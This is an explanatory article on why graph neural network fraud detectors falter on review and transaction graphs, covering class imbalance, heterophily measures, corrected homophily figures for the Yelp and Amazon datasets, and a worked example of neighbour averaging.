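# Why graph neural networks fail on fraud graphs: class imbalance, heterophily and adversarial manipulation

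## Fraud graphs, graph neural networks and the terms used here

Graph-based fraud detection looks for fraud in the links between accounts, reviews, claims or transactions, as well as in each record alone. It uses a fraud graph, a network whose nodes are these records and whose edges connect records that share something, such as a device or a product. Many detectors are graph neural networks (GNNs), which score each node partly from the nodes around it. This helps because people tend to commit fraud in groups, but it also causes problems, since fraudsters are few and most of their links may lead to honest people, sometimes because the fraudsters arranged it.

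### A paid reviewer as a node

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes five-star reviews for pay. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes how sellers recruit such people through Facebook and reward them with free products or a commission. This customer has reviewed two gadgets for pay. She has also reviewed a popular set of guitar strings, unpaid, because she plays the guitar. Hundreds of honest customers have reviewed the same strings.

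*Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) builds a graph whose nodes are 11,944 Amazon users who reviewed musical instruments. An edge joins any two users who reviewed at least one product in common, so someone paid to review guitar strings is connected to every honest customer who reviewed them. Edges also join users who gave the same star rating within the same week, and users whose review texts are among the 5% most alike. Each node has 25 features, which are numbers that describe the user. The labels come from other shoppers' votes. A user whose reviews drew more than 80% helpful votes counts as benign, and one with less than 20% counts as fraudulent, so 9.5% of the nodes are labelled fraudulent. The votes are only a stand-in for fraud, and an honest reviewer whose reviews are unhelpful can be labelled a fraudster.

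The graph is dense. Shared products alone give the average user about 29 neighbours, and the three rules together give about 740. Users don't choose most of these neighbours, since one five-star rating in a busy week is enough to link a user to many others.

Other fraud graphs use different rules for nodes and edges. Dou and colleagues also built one from Yelp in which the nodes are reviews, and an edge can mean that two reviews have the same author. *Graph neural networks for financial fraud detection* (Cheng, Zou and colleagues, 2025) explains that in finance the nodes may be accounts and the edges payments, or an edge may join two accounts whose devices and behaviour are similar beyond some threshold. The same person can therefore have quite different neighbours depending on which rules the defender chooses.

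Links are useful because bought reviews leave a trace in them, even though each review may look fine by itself. A researcher who collected data from private Facebook groups where sellers buy reviews explained in the magazine Nautilus that these sellers must draw on a fairly small pool of people, so the same reviewers turn up on one suspect product after another. Amazon's *Behind the scenes*, a company account of how it polices reviews, lists ties to other accounts among the data its models use and mentions deep graph neural networks among its tools.

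### Message passing

A GNN starts from each node's features and then revises them in layers. In every layer a node receives a summary of its neighbours' current representations and combines it with its own. This step is message passing, and most GNNs are versions of one formula:

$$h_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\Big(h_v^{(l-1)},\ \mathrm{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{(l-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big)$$

Here $v$ is a node, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $h_v^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers that represents $v$ after layer $l$. At layer 0, that list is the node's features. AGGREGATE combines the neighbours' lists into one, regardless of their order, for instance by taking their mean. UPDATE merges the result with the node's own list from the previous layer. After two layers, a node's representation also depends on its neighbours' neighbours. A last step turns the final representation into a fraud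 score. AGGREGATE and UPDATE can both contain weights, which training adjusts so that the scores fit the labelled nodes.

A node's own features, as distinct from what it receives from neighbours, are its ego features. Designs differ a good deal in how they treat them. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), which adds a link from every node to itself and then takes a weighted average over the whole neighbourhood. The node becomes one of its own neighbours. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, proposed GraphSAGE, which averages only the neighbours and puts the result next to the node's own representation without mixing them. Hamilton and colleagues wrote the GCN in nearly equivalent form as a plain mean, which makes the two easy to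 compare:

$$\text{GCN:}\quad h_v \leftarrow \sigma\big(W \cdot \mathrm{MEAN}(\{h_v\} \cup \{h_u : u \in N(v)\})\big)$$

$$\text{GraphSAGE:}\quad h_v \leftarrow \sigma\big(W \cdot \mathrm{CONCAT}(h_v,\ \mathrm{MEAN}\{h_u : u \in N(v)\})\big)$$

$W$ holds the trained weights, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and CONCAT sets two lists end to end. (GraphSAGE also allows other ways of aggregating than the mean.)

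Suppose every account has a single feature, which is 1 if all its reviews have five stars and 0 otherwise. The paid reviewer has the value 1 and nine honest neighbours with 0, so the GCN's mean over the ten is 0.1. An honest customer with the value 0 and nine neighbours, one of whom is the paid reviewer, also gets 0.1, so nothing the layer does afterwards can separate the two accounts. GraphSAGE keeps an account's own value separate from its neighbours' mean, which gives (1, 0) for the fraudster and (0, 0.11) for the customer. A real detector has more than one feature and one layer to work with, but this simplified example shows that mixing can erase the difference between a fraudster and an honest customer. Hamilton and colleagues reported significant gains from keeping the two parts separate, though they used citation, Reddit and protein data, none of which involves people trying to avoid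 detection.

GraphSAGE also uses a fixed-size random sample of each node's neighbours instead of all of them. The experiments used 25 neighbours per node in one layer and 10 in the other. This matters for dense graphs, because any single pass leaves out most of the links of a user with 740 neighbours.

### Rare fraud and how to score a detector

Class imbalance means that one class, here fraud, is a small share of all nodes. *GADBench* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2023) provides ten real graphs for testing detectors, in which the share of anomalous nodes ranges from 1.3% in a graph of borrowers to 21.8% in a graph of crowd workers. In practice, fraud is often well under 1% of activity, according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026), a broad survey. Researchers therefore tend to test detectors on less imbalanced data than a bank or a marketplace faces.

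Class imbalance harms training because every labelled node counts towards the error that training reduces. When honest nodes outnumber fraudulent ones a hundred to one, a model can remove most of that error by labelling every node honest. Imbalance also makes accuracy, the most familiar measure of success, misleading. If 10 of 1,000 accounts are fraudulent, a detector that labels every account honest is 99% accurate but catches no fraud.

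Studies of fraud detection therefore mostly judge how well a detector ranks nodes from most to least suspicious. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random fraud node ranks above a random benign one, so a random ordering scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) is usually computed as average precision, which is the share of fraudulent nodes in the ranking up to and including each fraud node, averaged over all fraud nodes. A random ordering scores roughly the share of fraud in the data, here 0.01.

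Tang and colleagues give an example in which AUROC and AUPRC differ widely. A graph of 1,000 nodes contains ten fraud nodes, and a model ranks them 11th to 20th, so an investigator who could check only the top ten would find no fraud. Each fraud node ranks above 980 of the 990 benign nodes, which gives an AUROC of 980/990, or 0.99. AUPRC averages the share of fraud nodes from the top of the ranking down to each fraud node. That share rises from 1/11 at the first fraud node to 10/20 at the last, and the average is 0.33.

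The gap between AUROC and AUPRC widens as fraud gets rarer. If this example had ten times as many honest accounts, 9,900, and the detector made mistakes at the same rate, 100 honest accounts would outrank the ten frauds. AUROC would stay at 0.99, but AUPRC would fall to about 0.05. AUROC therefore does not reflect how many false alarms an investigator must check. AUPRC scores from graphs with different shares of fraud cannot be compared directly. A result on a graph with 14.5% fraud, such as the Yelp one, is a poor predictor of AUPRC where one case in a thousand is fraud.

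### Who is linked to whom

Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to share a label, and heterophily is the opposite tendency. (Heterophily is not heterogeneity, which means that a graph has several types of node or edge. Fraud graphs often have both.) The usual measure is edge homophily, which Zhu, Heimann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, define as the share of all edges that join nodes with the same label:

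$$h = \frac{|\{(u,v) \in E : y_u = y_v\}|}{|E|}$$

$E$ is the set of edges and $y_u$ is the label of node $u$. A value near 1 means strong homophily and a value near 0 means strong heterophily.

On fraud graphs, edge homophily can mislead in much the same way as accuracy does. A graph might have 1,000 accounts with ten links each, including ten fraudsters who link only to honest accounts. Of its 5,000 edges, 100 join a fraudster to an honest account and the rest join two honest accounts, so edge homophily is 0.98. Fraud-node homophily, the share of a fraud node's neighbours that are also fraudulent, is zero. Adjusted homophily, which corrects edge homophily for what class sizes and degrees would give by chance, is about −0.01. *Graph Neural Networks for Graphs with Heterophily* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes adjusted homophily in its survey of such measures.

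How fraudsters connect has to be measured, and the literature describes two patterns. Bahi describes a dense ring of fraudsters with a few extra links to legitimate accounts for disguise. Zheng and colleagues use online transaction networks, in which fraudsters connect to customers more than to one another, as a standard example of heterophily. Both patterns can occur, in different graphs or in the same graph under different rules for drawing edges.

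Fraudsters create some of the mixing deliberately. Dou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of camouflage. In feature camouflage, a fraudster makes its attributes look like those of honest users, for instance by adding special characters to a fake review to get it past a text filter, or by having a language model write the review. In relation camouflage, a fraudster connects to many honest users so that its neighbourhood looks normal. On a review site, it can do this just by posting ordinary reviews of ordinary products.

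Relation camouflage produces heterophily, but heterophily can also arise without camouflage. A paid reviewer who bought guitar strings because she plays the guitar has the same edges as one who reviewed them for cover, so the graph alone is not enough to distinguish them. Their intent does not affect the detector's accuracy, but it matters for security because a fraudster who adds honest links on purpose can add more whenever detection improves. Osborne reports that review brokers have kept up with detection by finding increasingly sophisticated ways to evade it, but does not report that adding honest links is one of them.

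### What an attacker can change

An evasion attack changes a model's input after training. For example, the paid reviewer adds a dozen harmless reviews, and the unchanged detector gives her a lower score. A poisoning attack changes the training data, for instance through accounts that gather helpful votes until they are labeled benign. A graph injection attack adds new nodes and their edges without changing existing ones. It can be used for evasion or poisoning, depending on when the new accounts arrive. A surrogate model is a stand-in detector that an attacker uses to plan an attack without access to the real one. Attack studies usually report a misclassification rate, the share of targeted fraud nodes that the detector labels benign.

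How much these attacks matter depends on what fraudsters can change. They control their own accounts, what those accounts post and, within limits, whom they connect to. Bahi notes that an adversary can shift a prediction by adding a few edges, which takes only some new accounts or transactions. In the Amazon graph, fraudsters can connect to other users without their consent, because reviewing a popular product creates an edge to everyone else who reviewed it. Edges are harder to add in a payment graph, where each one requires a payment, and in a graph of loan guarantors, where each one presumably requires somebody to stand as guarantor.

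Fraudsters mostly cannot change other people's records. According to Amazon, only a review's author can edit it once it is posted, and only the company can suppress it. A fraudster therefore cannot rewrite honest customers' reviews or remove the edges those reviews create. Fraudsters also do not set the rule the defender uses to draw edges, and some of the signals Amazon uses, such as sign-in activity and customers' abuse reports, are hard to fake or outside their control. A simulated attack that has to delete a link between two honest shoppers is no threat to a review site, even if it works in simulation. However, Dou and colleagues cite evidence that fraudsters probe the graphs defenders use and adjust their behaviour.

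A detector may well be inaccurate without being easy to attack, because rare fraud and mixed neighbourhoods, which lower accuracy, do not necessarily help an attacker. A lone fraudster has almost no influence on how rare fraud is, although opening accounts cheaply gives it some. It has much more influence on its own neighbourhood, but adding honest neighbours helps only if the detector responds in the fraudster's favour. A detector that keeps a node's own (ego) features separate from its neighbours' may hardly react, or it may have learned in training to associate many unrelated honest neighbours with fraud.

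## Observations: how fraudsters blend in and how mixed their neighbourhoods are

Fraudsters try to blend in with honest users, and in the graphs that researchers use most, the great majority of a fraudster's neighbours are honest. The measurements support camouflage as the explanation for these neighbourhoods much less than the literature suggests. When fraud is rare, an account that links to others at random will also have mostly honest neighbours, and some rules for drawing edges give a fraudster mostly honest neighbours whatever it does.

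### What fraudsters do to blend in

Much of the evidence for deliberate camouflage concerns crowd workers, people paid to do small online tasks, sometimes including posting fake reviews. Dou and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such workers committing opinion fraud on social networks. The workers post ordinary reviews for cover and connect to users with good reputations. Dou and colleagues rely on other people's studies for both relation and feature camouflage. Their own data are graphs that have already been built, and you cannot tell from them whether someone wrote a review for cover.

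Auction fraud is easier to follow because the fraudsters divide the work. *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description* (2014), a survey, reports that auction fraud accounted for about 25% of the complaints to the US Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2008. In the most common form, a seller takes the money and never ships the goods. The seller first builds a good reputation by "selling" cheap items to accomplices, who leave good feedback, and then occasionally cheats an honest buyer. The survey draws on 2006 work by Chau and colleagues, who tested one of the first graph-based fraud detectors on a large crawl of eBay.

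Most of this seller's neighbours are accomplices. The survey treats accomplices as a separate class and therefore finds considerable heterophily. A dataset with only two labels would have to count them as either fraudulent or benign. If it counted them as fraudulent, the seller's neighbourhood would be strongly homophilous. The measured heterophily therefore depends as much on the labels as on the seller's behaviour. The survey also says that blending in is hard because fraudsters see only their own part of the graph and don't know what a normal pattern of links looks like. This is compatible with the evidence of probing that Dou and colleagues cite, since a fraudster who can't see the whole graph can still learn by trial and error which accounts survive.

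Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) studied a third setting, websites, in *Label Information Enhanced Fraud Detection against Low Homophily in Graphs*. They built a graph of 13.3 million sites from the logs of the Chinese search company Baidu. One kind of edge joins two sites when a click leads from one to the other, and another joins sites that link to each other. The fraudulent sites plagiarise content, spam or phish. Wang and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent site that disguises itself by connecting to benign ones, and argue that such behaviour might lower homophily. They do not count how many of these links were placed as a disguise, and a plagiarised page may link to honest sites only because the original did.

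*eFraudCom* (2022), which presents a fraud detector for Alibaba's marketplace Taobao, reports that existing e-commerce detectors lose accuracy as fraud patterns change, because they learn from known fraud. Its designers had their system learn normal behaviour as well, which they considered more stable. Fraudsters on Taobao evidently adapt, but the loss of accuracy does not show whether they change their texts, their products or their links.

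### How researchers built the Yelp and Amazon graphs

Most measurements of mixed neighbourhoods come from the Yelp and Amazon graphs that Dou and colleagues assembled. In the Yelp graph, which the literature calls YelpChi, the nodes are 45,954 reviews of hotels and restaurants, each with 32 hand-made features. Three rules draw the edges:

- Two reviews have the same author.
- Two reviews concern the same business and appeared in the same month.
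- Two reviews concern the same business and give the same number of stars.

The rules produce very different numbers of edges. An average review has about 2 neighbours by the same author, 25 from the same business and month, and 148 with the same business and star rating. If the three relations are merged into one graph, most of its edges therefore link reviews that share a business and star rating.

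*Relevance-Aware Anomalous Users Detection in Social Network via Graph Neural Network* (2021) builds a different graph from the same reviews. It keeps the rule linking reviews by the same author, but links reviews of the same product regardless of star rating and has a separate relation for reviews from the same month. The reviews therefore have different neighbours in the two graphs, even though the reviewers' behaviour is the same.

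The Yelp dataset takes its labels from Yelp's own review filter, counting recommended reviews as legitimate and filtered ones as fraudulent. *CRoC* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies with few labels, counts 6,677 fraudulent reviews, or 14.53%. The filter is proprietary, as *Let Relations Speak* (2026) notes, so outsiders cannot check which signals it uses. If the filter takes an author's history into account, it will tend to give all of that author's reviews the same label, and part of the homophily in the same-author relation will come from the filter.

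Papers disagree about how much fraud the Amazon graph contains because users whose share of helpful votes lies between 20% and 80% fit neither label. CRoC counts 821 fraudulent users among all 11,944, or 6.87%. Dou and colleagues give 9.5%, which matches 821 out of roughly 8,640 users. The other 3,300 or so presumably fall between the two thresholds, and papers that report 6.87% count them as benign.

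### What the corrected measurements show

Dou and colleagues needed evidence of camouflage to motivate CARE-GNN, a detector that filters out dissimilar neighbours. They measured "label similarity", which depends on whether two connected nodes have the same label, but their paper is ambiguous about how they calculated it. In one passage, they say they normalised by the total number of edges, which suggests edge homophily. In another, they explain a score of 0.05 by saying that only 5% of a fraudulent review's neighbours share its label, which is fraud-node homophily.

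Dou and colleagues computed the scores for fraud nodes only, according to the code repository they published with the paper. The proportions of legitimate and filtered reviews on Yelp also support this. If edges were placed at random, about 75% of them would join reviews with the same label, since most reviews are legitimate. For the share among all edges to be as low as 0.18, filtered reviews would need to account for more than 40% of all edge ends, though they make up 14.5% of the reviews.

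The repository also contains a June 2021 correction that replaces the published scores, described there as "incorrect". The table gives both versions. Its last column is the share of fraud in the whole graph, which is roughly the share of fraudulent neighbours a fraud node would have if edges formed regardless of label.

| Relation | Edges | Printed in 2020 | Corrected in 2021 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
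| Yelp: same author | 49,315 | 0.90 | 0.909 | 0.145 |
| Yelp: same business and month | 573,616 | 0.05 | 0.176 | 0.145 |
| Yelp: same business and stars | 3,402,743 | 0.05 | 0.186 | 0.145 |
| Yelp: all merged | 3,846,979 | 0.07 | 0.184 | 0.145 |
| Amazon: shared product | 175,608 | 0.19 | 0.167 | 0.069 |
| Amazon: same stars within a week | 3,566,479 | 0.04 | 0.056 | 0.069 |
| Amazon: similar text | 1,036,737 | 0.03 | 0.053 | 0.069 |
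| Amazon: all merged | 4,398,392 | 0.05 | 0.072 | 0.069 |

The corrected Yelp scores of 0.176 and 0.186 are somewhat above chance. The uncorrected score of 0.05 would have meant that a fraudulent review had about a third as many fraudulent neighbours as chance predicts, strongly suggesting that fraudsters keep apart. Reviews by the same author are about six times as likely as chance to share the fraud label, but these edges make up little more than 1% of the merged graph and barely affect its score.

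On Amazon, fraudulent users share products with each other about 2.4 times as often as chance predicts. Under the other two rules for connecting users, they are linked slightly less often than chance predicts, and in the merged graph about as often. These comparisons count unlabelled users as benign. If those users were left out, the chance level would be 0.095 and the merged graph's score would be somewhat below it.

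The old numbers continued to appear after they were corrected. *Improving Fraud Detection via Hierarchical Attention-based Graph Neural Network* (2022) repeats them and adds scores between 0.01 and 0.12 for a graph of short messages, 8.2% of which are fraudulent. If the added scores come from the original calculation, they are probably wrong too. Wang and colleagues give the corrected values, but with a formula for the share of all edges that join nodes with the same label. A reader who took the formula literally would conclude that four in five edges on Yelp join a fraudulent review to a legitimate one.

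Their table also gives scores for the Baidu graph, 0.41 for clicks between sites and 0.14 for hyperlinks. These presumably measure fraud-node homophily, as the Yelp and Amazon entries do. About 7.5% of the sites are fraudulent, so fraudulent sites are connected to one another by clicks more than five times as often as chance predicts, and by hyperlinks nearly twice as often. Most neighbours of a fraudulent site are honest, which fits Wang and colleagues' description of the graph as low in homophily, but fraudulent sites still cluster.

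The evidence for feature camouflage is weaker. Dou and colleagues scored the similarity of connected nodes' features from 0 to 1, and took high scores as a sign that fraudsters copy honest users. The published scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.83, but the corrected ones are about 0.99 on Yelp under every relation and between 0.69 and 0.71 on Amazon. There is no comparison score for pairs of honest users. On Yelp, the score is nearly the same whether 91% or 18% of a fraudulent review's neighbours are fraudulent, so it cannot distinguish disguised reviews from undisguised ones.

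In the same paper, however, a simple classifier that used only each user's own features did about as well on the Amazon graph as the full graph model. Dou and colleagues say this is because the features already give enough information to tell fraudsters from honest users. If the fraudsters in that graph tried to disguise their features, they mostly failed.

### Edge homophily and the chance baseline

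Edge homophily would have hidden most of these differences, because it rises with class imbalance even when labels have no effect on which nodes connect. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives the example of two 100-node graphs in which any two nodes have a 50% chance of sharing an edge, regardless of their labels. With 50 nodes in each class, the expected edge homophily is 0.5. With 98 in one class and 2 in the other, it is 0.9608, because both ends of a random edge fall in the large class with probability 0.98² and in the small one with probability 0.02².

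Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, recommend adjusted homophily instead. It subtracts from edge homophily what chance would give, and rescales the result so that a graph with only same-label edges scores 1:

$$h_{adj} = \frac{h_{edge} - \sum_k \bar{p}(k)^2}{1 - \sum_k \bar{p}(k)^2}, \qquad \bar{p}(k) = \frac{D_k}{2|E|}$$

$D_k$ is the total number of links that nodes of class $k$ have, so $\bar{p}(k)$ is the share of all edge ends that belong to class $k$. This differs from the class's share of nodes when fraudsters have more or fewer links on average than other people.

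The earlier graph has 1,000 accounts with ten links each, and its ten fraudsters link only to honest accounts. Fraudsters hold 100 of the 10,000 edge ends, so the edge homophily expected by chance is 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802. The actual value is 0.98, so adjusted homophily is (0.98 − 0.9802)/0.0198, or about −0.01. If the ten fraudsters instead form a ring in which each links to the other nine and to one honest account, only 10 of the 5,000 edges are mixed. Edge homophily then rises from 0.98 to 0.998, a change that is easy to miss, while adjusted homophily rises from about −0.01 to 0.90.

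Lim, Hohne and colleagues (2021) introduced a related correction in *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs*. For each class, they take the share of links that stay within the class and subtract the class's share of nodes. They then add up the positive results and divide by the number of classes minus one. *Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* (2024) reports a score of 0.0538 for YelpChi.

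When two classes both keep more links inside than their size predicts, the score equals adjusted homophily, because the subtracted shares add up to 1. Yelp meets this condition. The corrected figure for fraudulent reviews, 0.184 against the 0.145 predicted by their size, accounts for about 0.039 of the score of 0.054, so legitimate reviews must supply the rest. Adjusted homophily on the merged graph is therefore about 0.05, which means that fraudulent and legitimate reviews are linked almost at random, with a slight tendency to link within their own class.

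*Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* treats any score below 0.5 as a sign of a highly heterophilic graph. That threshold doesn't suit the measure, because randomly wired graphs score about 0, the lowest possible score. Lim and colleagues point out that the measure does not distinguish heterophily from edges that are independent of labels. *New Benchmarks for Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* (2021) uses YelpChi as an example of a non-homophilous graph, which is fair but does not imply that fraudulent reviews are linked to each other less often than chance.

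Adjusted homophily has a weakness of its own when fraud is rare, which is that it can hardly fall below zero. In the example with ten fraudsters, complete avoidance of one another scores −0.01 and random wiring scores 0. Mironov and Prokhorenkova object that the lowest possible value differs from graph to graph, and propose unbiased homophily, which for two classes is

$$h_{unb} = \frac{\sqrt{c_{ff}\,c_{bb}} - c_{fb}}{\sqrt{c_{ff}\,c_{bb}} + c_{fb}}$$

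Here $c_{ff}$ and $c_{bb}$ are the shares of edges within the fraudulent and the benign class, and $c_{fb}$ is half the share of mixed edges. The measure is 1 when no edge is mixed, 0 under random wiring and −1 when every edge is mixed. It is also −1 for the ten fraudsters who never link to one another, since $c_{ff}$ is zero. This is weak evidence of avoidance, because if the same ten accounts had linked at random, they would still have had no links to each other about 60% of the time. Ten fraudsters are too few for any measure to give a clear signal.

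Larger fraud graphs give firmer results. Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *GraphLand*, report unbiased homophily for three of them, and all three lie above zero:

- In a review service covering two large cities, an edge joins users who often review the same organisations. Unbiased homophily for users who post fraudulent reviews is 0.69.
- In a graph of 2.9 million websites, an edge means that at least one user followed a link from one site to the other. The score for fraudulent sites is 0.32.
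- On the crowdsourcing platform Toloka, an edge joins workers who did the same task. The score for workers whom a project banned is 0.10.

The merged review graph's score, back-calculated from the Yelp figures, would also be about 0.10. On balance, fraudsters in these four graphs are linked to other fraudsters more often than expected by chance, though only slightly in two of them.

### Why Reddit's banned users have almost no banned neighbours

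The most extreme contrast in this literature comes from Reddit, where Ni, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection via Multi-Hypersphere Heterophilic Graph Learning* that on average 81.53% of an anomalous node's neighbours have a different label, against 0.55% for a normal node. They computed this share for each node and then averaged over nodes.

The way the graph is built explains most of this. According to *BOND* (2022), an outlier detection benchmark, the data cover one month of posts by the 10,000 most active users in the 1,000 most active subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). The anomalous nodes are users whom Reddit banned. Users and subreddits are both nodes, and *Anomaly Detection in Networks via Score-Based Generative Models* (2023) notes that they are not labelled as different types. *Predicting Properties of Nodes via Community-Aware Features* (2023)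 describes the graph as bipartite, meaning that every edge joins a user to a subreddit.

A banned user therefore cannot have a banned neighbour. All its neighbours are subreddits, which count as normal because Reddit's bans in these data apply only to users. Heterophily for banned users should then be 100%, but the reported figure is 18 percentage points lower, probably because the calculation counts each node as its own neighbour, as GCN does. The published edge counts fit this explanation. With 10,980 nodes averaging 14.30 links each, the graph has about 78,500 links. Counting each link in both directions and adding one self-link per node gives about 168,000 edges, and CRoC lists 168,016.

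If so, a banned user who posted in four subreddits has five neighbours, counting itself, and a heterophily of 80%. The reported average would then mostly reflect how many subreddits banned users post in. The low figure for normal nodes also comes from how the graph is built, because normal users have only normal neighbours and any mixing must come from the subreddits, which are far fewer. Testing whether banned users post in the same subreddits would require looking two steps away, at the other users of those subreddits.

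### How much of the mixing is deliberate

The rarity of fraud alone predicts most of the mixing between fraudulent and legitimate nodes on the standard graphs. On Yelp, 81.6% of a fraudulent review's neighbours are legitimate, compared with about 85.5% if edges were random. On Amazon the figures are 92.8% and 93.1%. Rarity would matter even more on realistic data. *Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* also uses an industrial graph of over a million nodes, with roughly 20 neighbours per node and 0.54% fraud. If its edges ignored labels, about nine in ten fraud nodes would have no fraudulent neighbour, even if no fraudster tried to hide.

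Some fraudsters on Yelp and Amazon may still be hiding. Two habits of paid reviewers affect fraud-node homophily in opposite ways. Those who work for the same sellers review the same products and so become neighbours, which raises it. Reviewing popular products as cover lowers it. A score near chance may mean that neither happens much, or that both happen and cancel out. The corrected figures rule out only the claim that camouflage has made neighbourhoods far more honest than they would otherwise be.

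The rules for drawing edges also have a large effect on how mixed neighbourhoods are, partly because they determine the graph's density. An average Amazon user has about 740 neighbours, or 6% of everyone in the graph. The more users a rule connects to each user, the closer the share of fraud in each neighbourhood tends to be to the share in the whole graph. Joining all users who gave the same star rating within the same week moves neighbourhoods some way towards that overall share.

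The rule for drawing edges can also create the mixing more directly. The paid reviewer with the guitar strings has hundreds of honest neighbours because one shared product is enough for an edge. If the rule required two, her neighbours would mostly be people who reviewed the same two gadgets for pay, and her neighbourhood would look homophilous even though her behaviour was the same. The review service in GraphLand, where an edge requires that two users often review the same organisations, has the highest homophily score of the three graphs there. Its platform and labels also differ from Amazon's, so the rule may not be the only reason.

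In synthetic data, the rule for creating edges can completely determine how mixed the neighbourhoods are. *TRAVELFRAUDBENCH* (2026), a generator of artificial fraud rings in travel bookings, reports a homophily of 1.0 for many kinds of edge, because the generator has ring members share devices and internet addresses only with one another. A detector tested on such a graph faces only the camouflage that the graph's designers included, and on these edges they left out links between fraudsters and legitimate users, the kind that matters most here.

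Undetected fraud also makes known fraud look more isolated than it is. Yelp's filter can label only the fraud it catches, so the reviews it misses count as legitimate. If a fraudulent review has ten neighbours, four of them fraudulent, and the filter has caught two of those four, the review's measured homophily is 0.2 instead of 0.4. The chance level falls too, because there appears to be less fraud overall, so the comparison with chance is distorted less than the raw score. The more serious problem is that the fraud class is missing the best-hidden fraudsters, whose neighbourhoods would reveal most about camouflage.

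Intent cannot be inferred from the labels any more than from the edges, because neither Yelp's filter nor Amazon's votes separate cover reviews from sincere ones. The order of events could be more useful. If accounts started to review popular products shortly after their first paid job, or soon after a platform tightened its checks, that would be much better evidence of intent than a snapshot of who is connected to whom. The standard graphs leave out this order, since their edges record that two reviews appeared in the same month or week, but not which month or week it was or what the author did next.

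## Theory: how averaging over neighbours hides a rare class

On the Yelp and Amazon graphs, fraudsters link to one another only slightly more often than they would by chance. This is close to the worst arrangement for a GNN that averages over neighbours, and it can be worse than one in which fraudsters never link to each other. A small calculation shows why.

### A worked example

In an invented graph, one account in ten is fraudulent and every account has nine neighbours. Each account has a single feature, such as a score for how repetitive its reviews are. Honest accounts average 0 and fraudsters average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A detector using only this score would have an AUROC of 0.92.

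Each link between a fraudster and an honest account counts in both of their neighbourhoods, so the fraudsters' neighbourhoods constrain those of the honest accounts. Let $a$ be fraud-node homophily. The average fraudster then has $9(1-a)$ honest neighbours. There are nine honest accounts for every fraudster, so the average honest account has $1-a$ fraudulent neighbours. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose every account has exactly the average mix for its class.

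A plain averaging layer, like GCN's, replaces each score with the mean of ten scores, the account's own and its neighbours'. For a fraudster, $1+9a$ of the ten come from fraudsters. For an honest account, $1-a$ do. The class averages become $2(1+9a)/10$ and $2(1-a)/10$, which differ by $2a$. Averaging ten scores also cuts the standard deviation from 1 to $1/\sqrt{10}$, so the new gap is

$$\frac{2a}{1/\sqrt{10}} = 2a\sqrt{10}$$

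A detector that keeps ego features separate, as GraphSAGE does, can use both an account's own score, which has a gap of 2, and the mean of its neighbours' scores, which has a gap of $2(10a-1)/3$. If the detector combines them optimally, the total gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared gaps. The table gives the gaps, with the AUROC in brackets.

| A fraudster's neighbours | Fraud-node homophily | Own score only | Plain averaging | Ego features separate |
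|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half are fraudulent | 0.5 | 2 (0.92) | 3.16 (0.99) | 3.33 (0.99) |
| Random wiring | 0.1 | 2 (0.92) | 0.63 (0.67) | 2.00 (0.92) |
| None are fraudulent | 0 | 2 (0.92) | 0 (0.50) | 2.11 (0.93) |

Averaging over neighbours reduces noise but also mixes the classes. The two effects balance when fraud-node homophily is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. Below that, when fewer than about three of a fraud node's nine neighbours are fraudulent, a plain averaging detector does worse than one that ignores the graph.

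In the last row, both classes average 0.2, so the signal cancels exactly. A fraudster's ten scores include one from a fraudster, its own, and an honest account's ten scores also include one, from a neighbour. The paid reviewer and her honest customer both ended up at 0.1 earlier for the same reason.

This cancellation depends on the number of neighbours. Suppose every account has 99 neighbours and fraudsters still link only to honest accounts. Honest accounts now have 11 fraudulent neighbours on average, while the only fraudulent score in a fraudster's average is still its own. The class averages are 0.22 for honest accounts and 0.02 for fraudsters, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the gap is again 2 standard deviations, but fraudsters now have the lower average. A classifier trained on these averages can learn that low values are suspicious, but one that still treats high values as suspicious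 would rank a fraudster above an honest account only 8% of the time.

Heterophily alone therefore does not make averaging fail. With 99 neighbours, the gap between the classes is 2 under complete heterophily and 0.2 under random wiring. Plain averaging destroys the signal when the two classes end up with nearly the same mix of scores. For $d$ neighbours, the mixes are identical when fraud-node homophily is $0.1 - 0.9/d$, which on a dense graph is just below the overall share of fraud.

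The measured graphs lie close to that point. If the same formula held on the merged Amazon graph, with about 740 neighbours per user and a fraud-node homophily of 0.072, plain averaging would shrink a gap of 2 to about 0.3. On the merged Yelp graph, with about 167 neighbours and a homophily of 0.184, it would shrink the gap to 1.3. With separate ego features, the gaps would be 2.0 on Amazon and 2.3 on Yelp. These figures are rough, because real neighbourhoods vary more than the example allows.

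Class imbalance also makes neighbourhoods less informative. If the classes were equally large and fraudsters linked only to honest accounts, honest accounts could have only fraudulent neighbours, and the neighbourhoods alone would separate the classes. When one account in ten is fraudulent, at most a ninth of the average honest account's neighbours can be fraudulent, so honest neighbourhoods look nearly the same whatever fraudsters do. If fraudsters then linked only to honest accounts, an account would need 81 neighbours for their mean score to be as informative as its own score. If 1% of accounts were fraudulent, it would need about 9,800.

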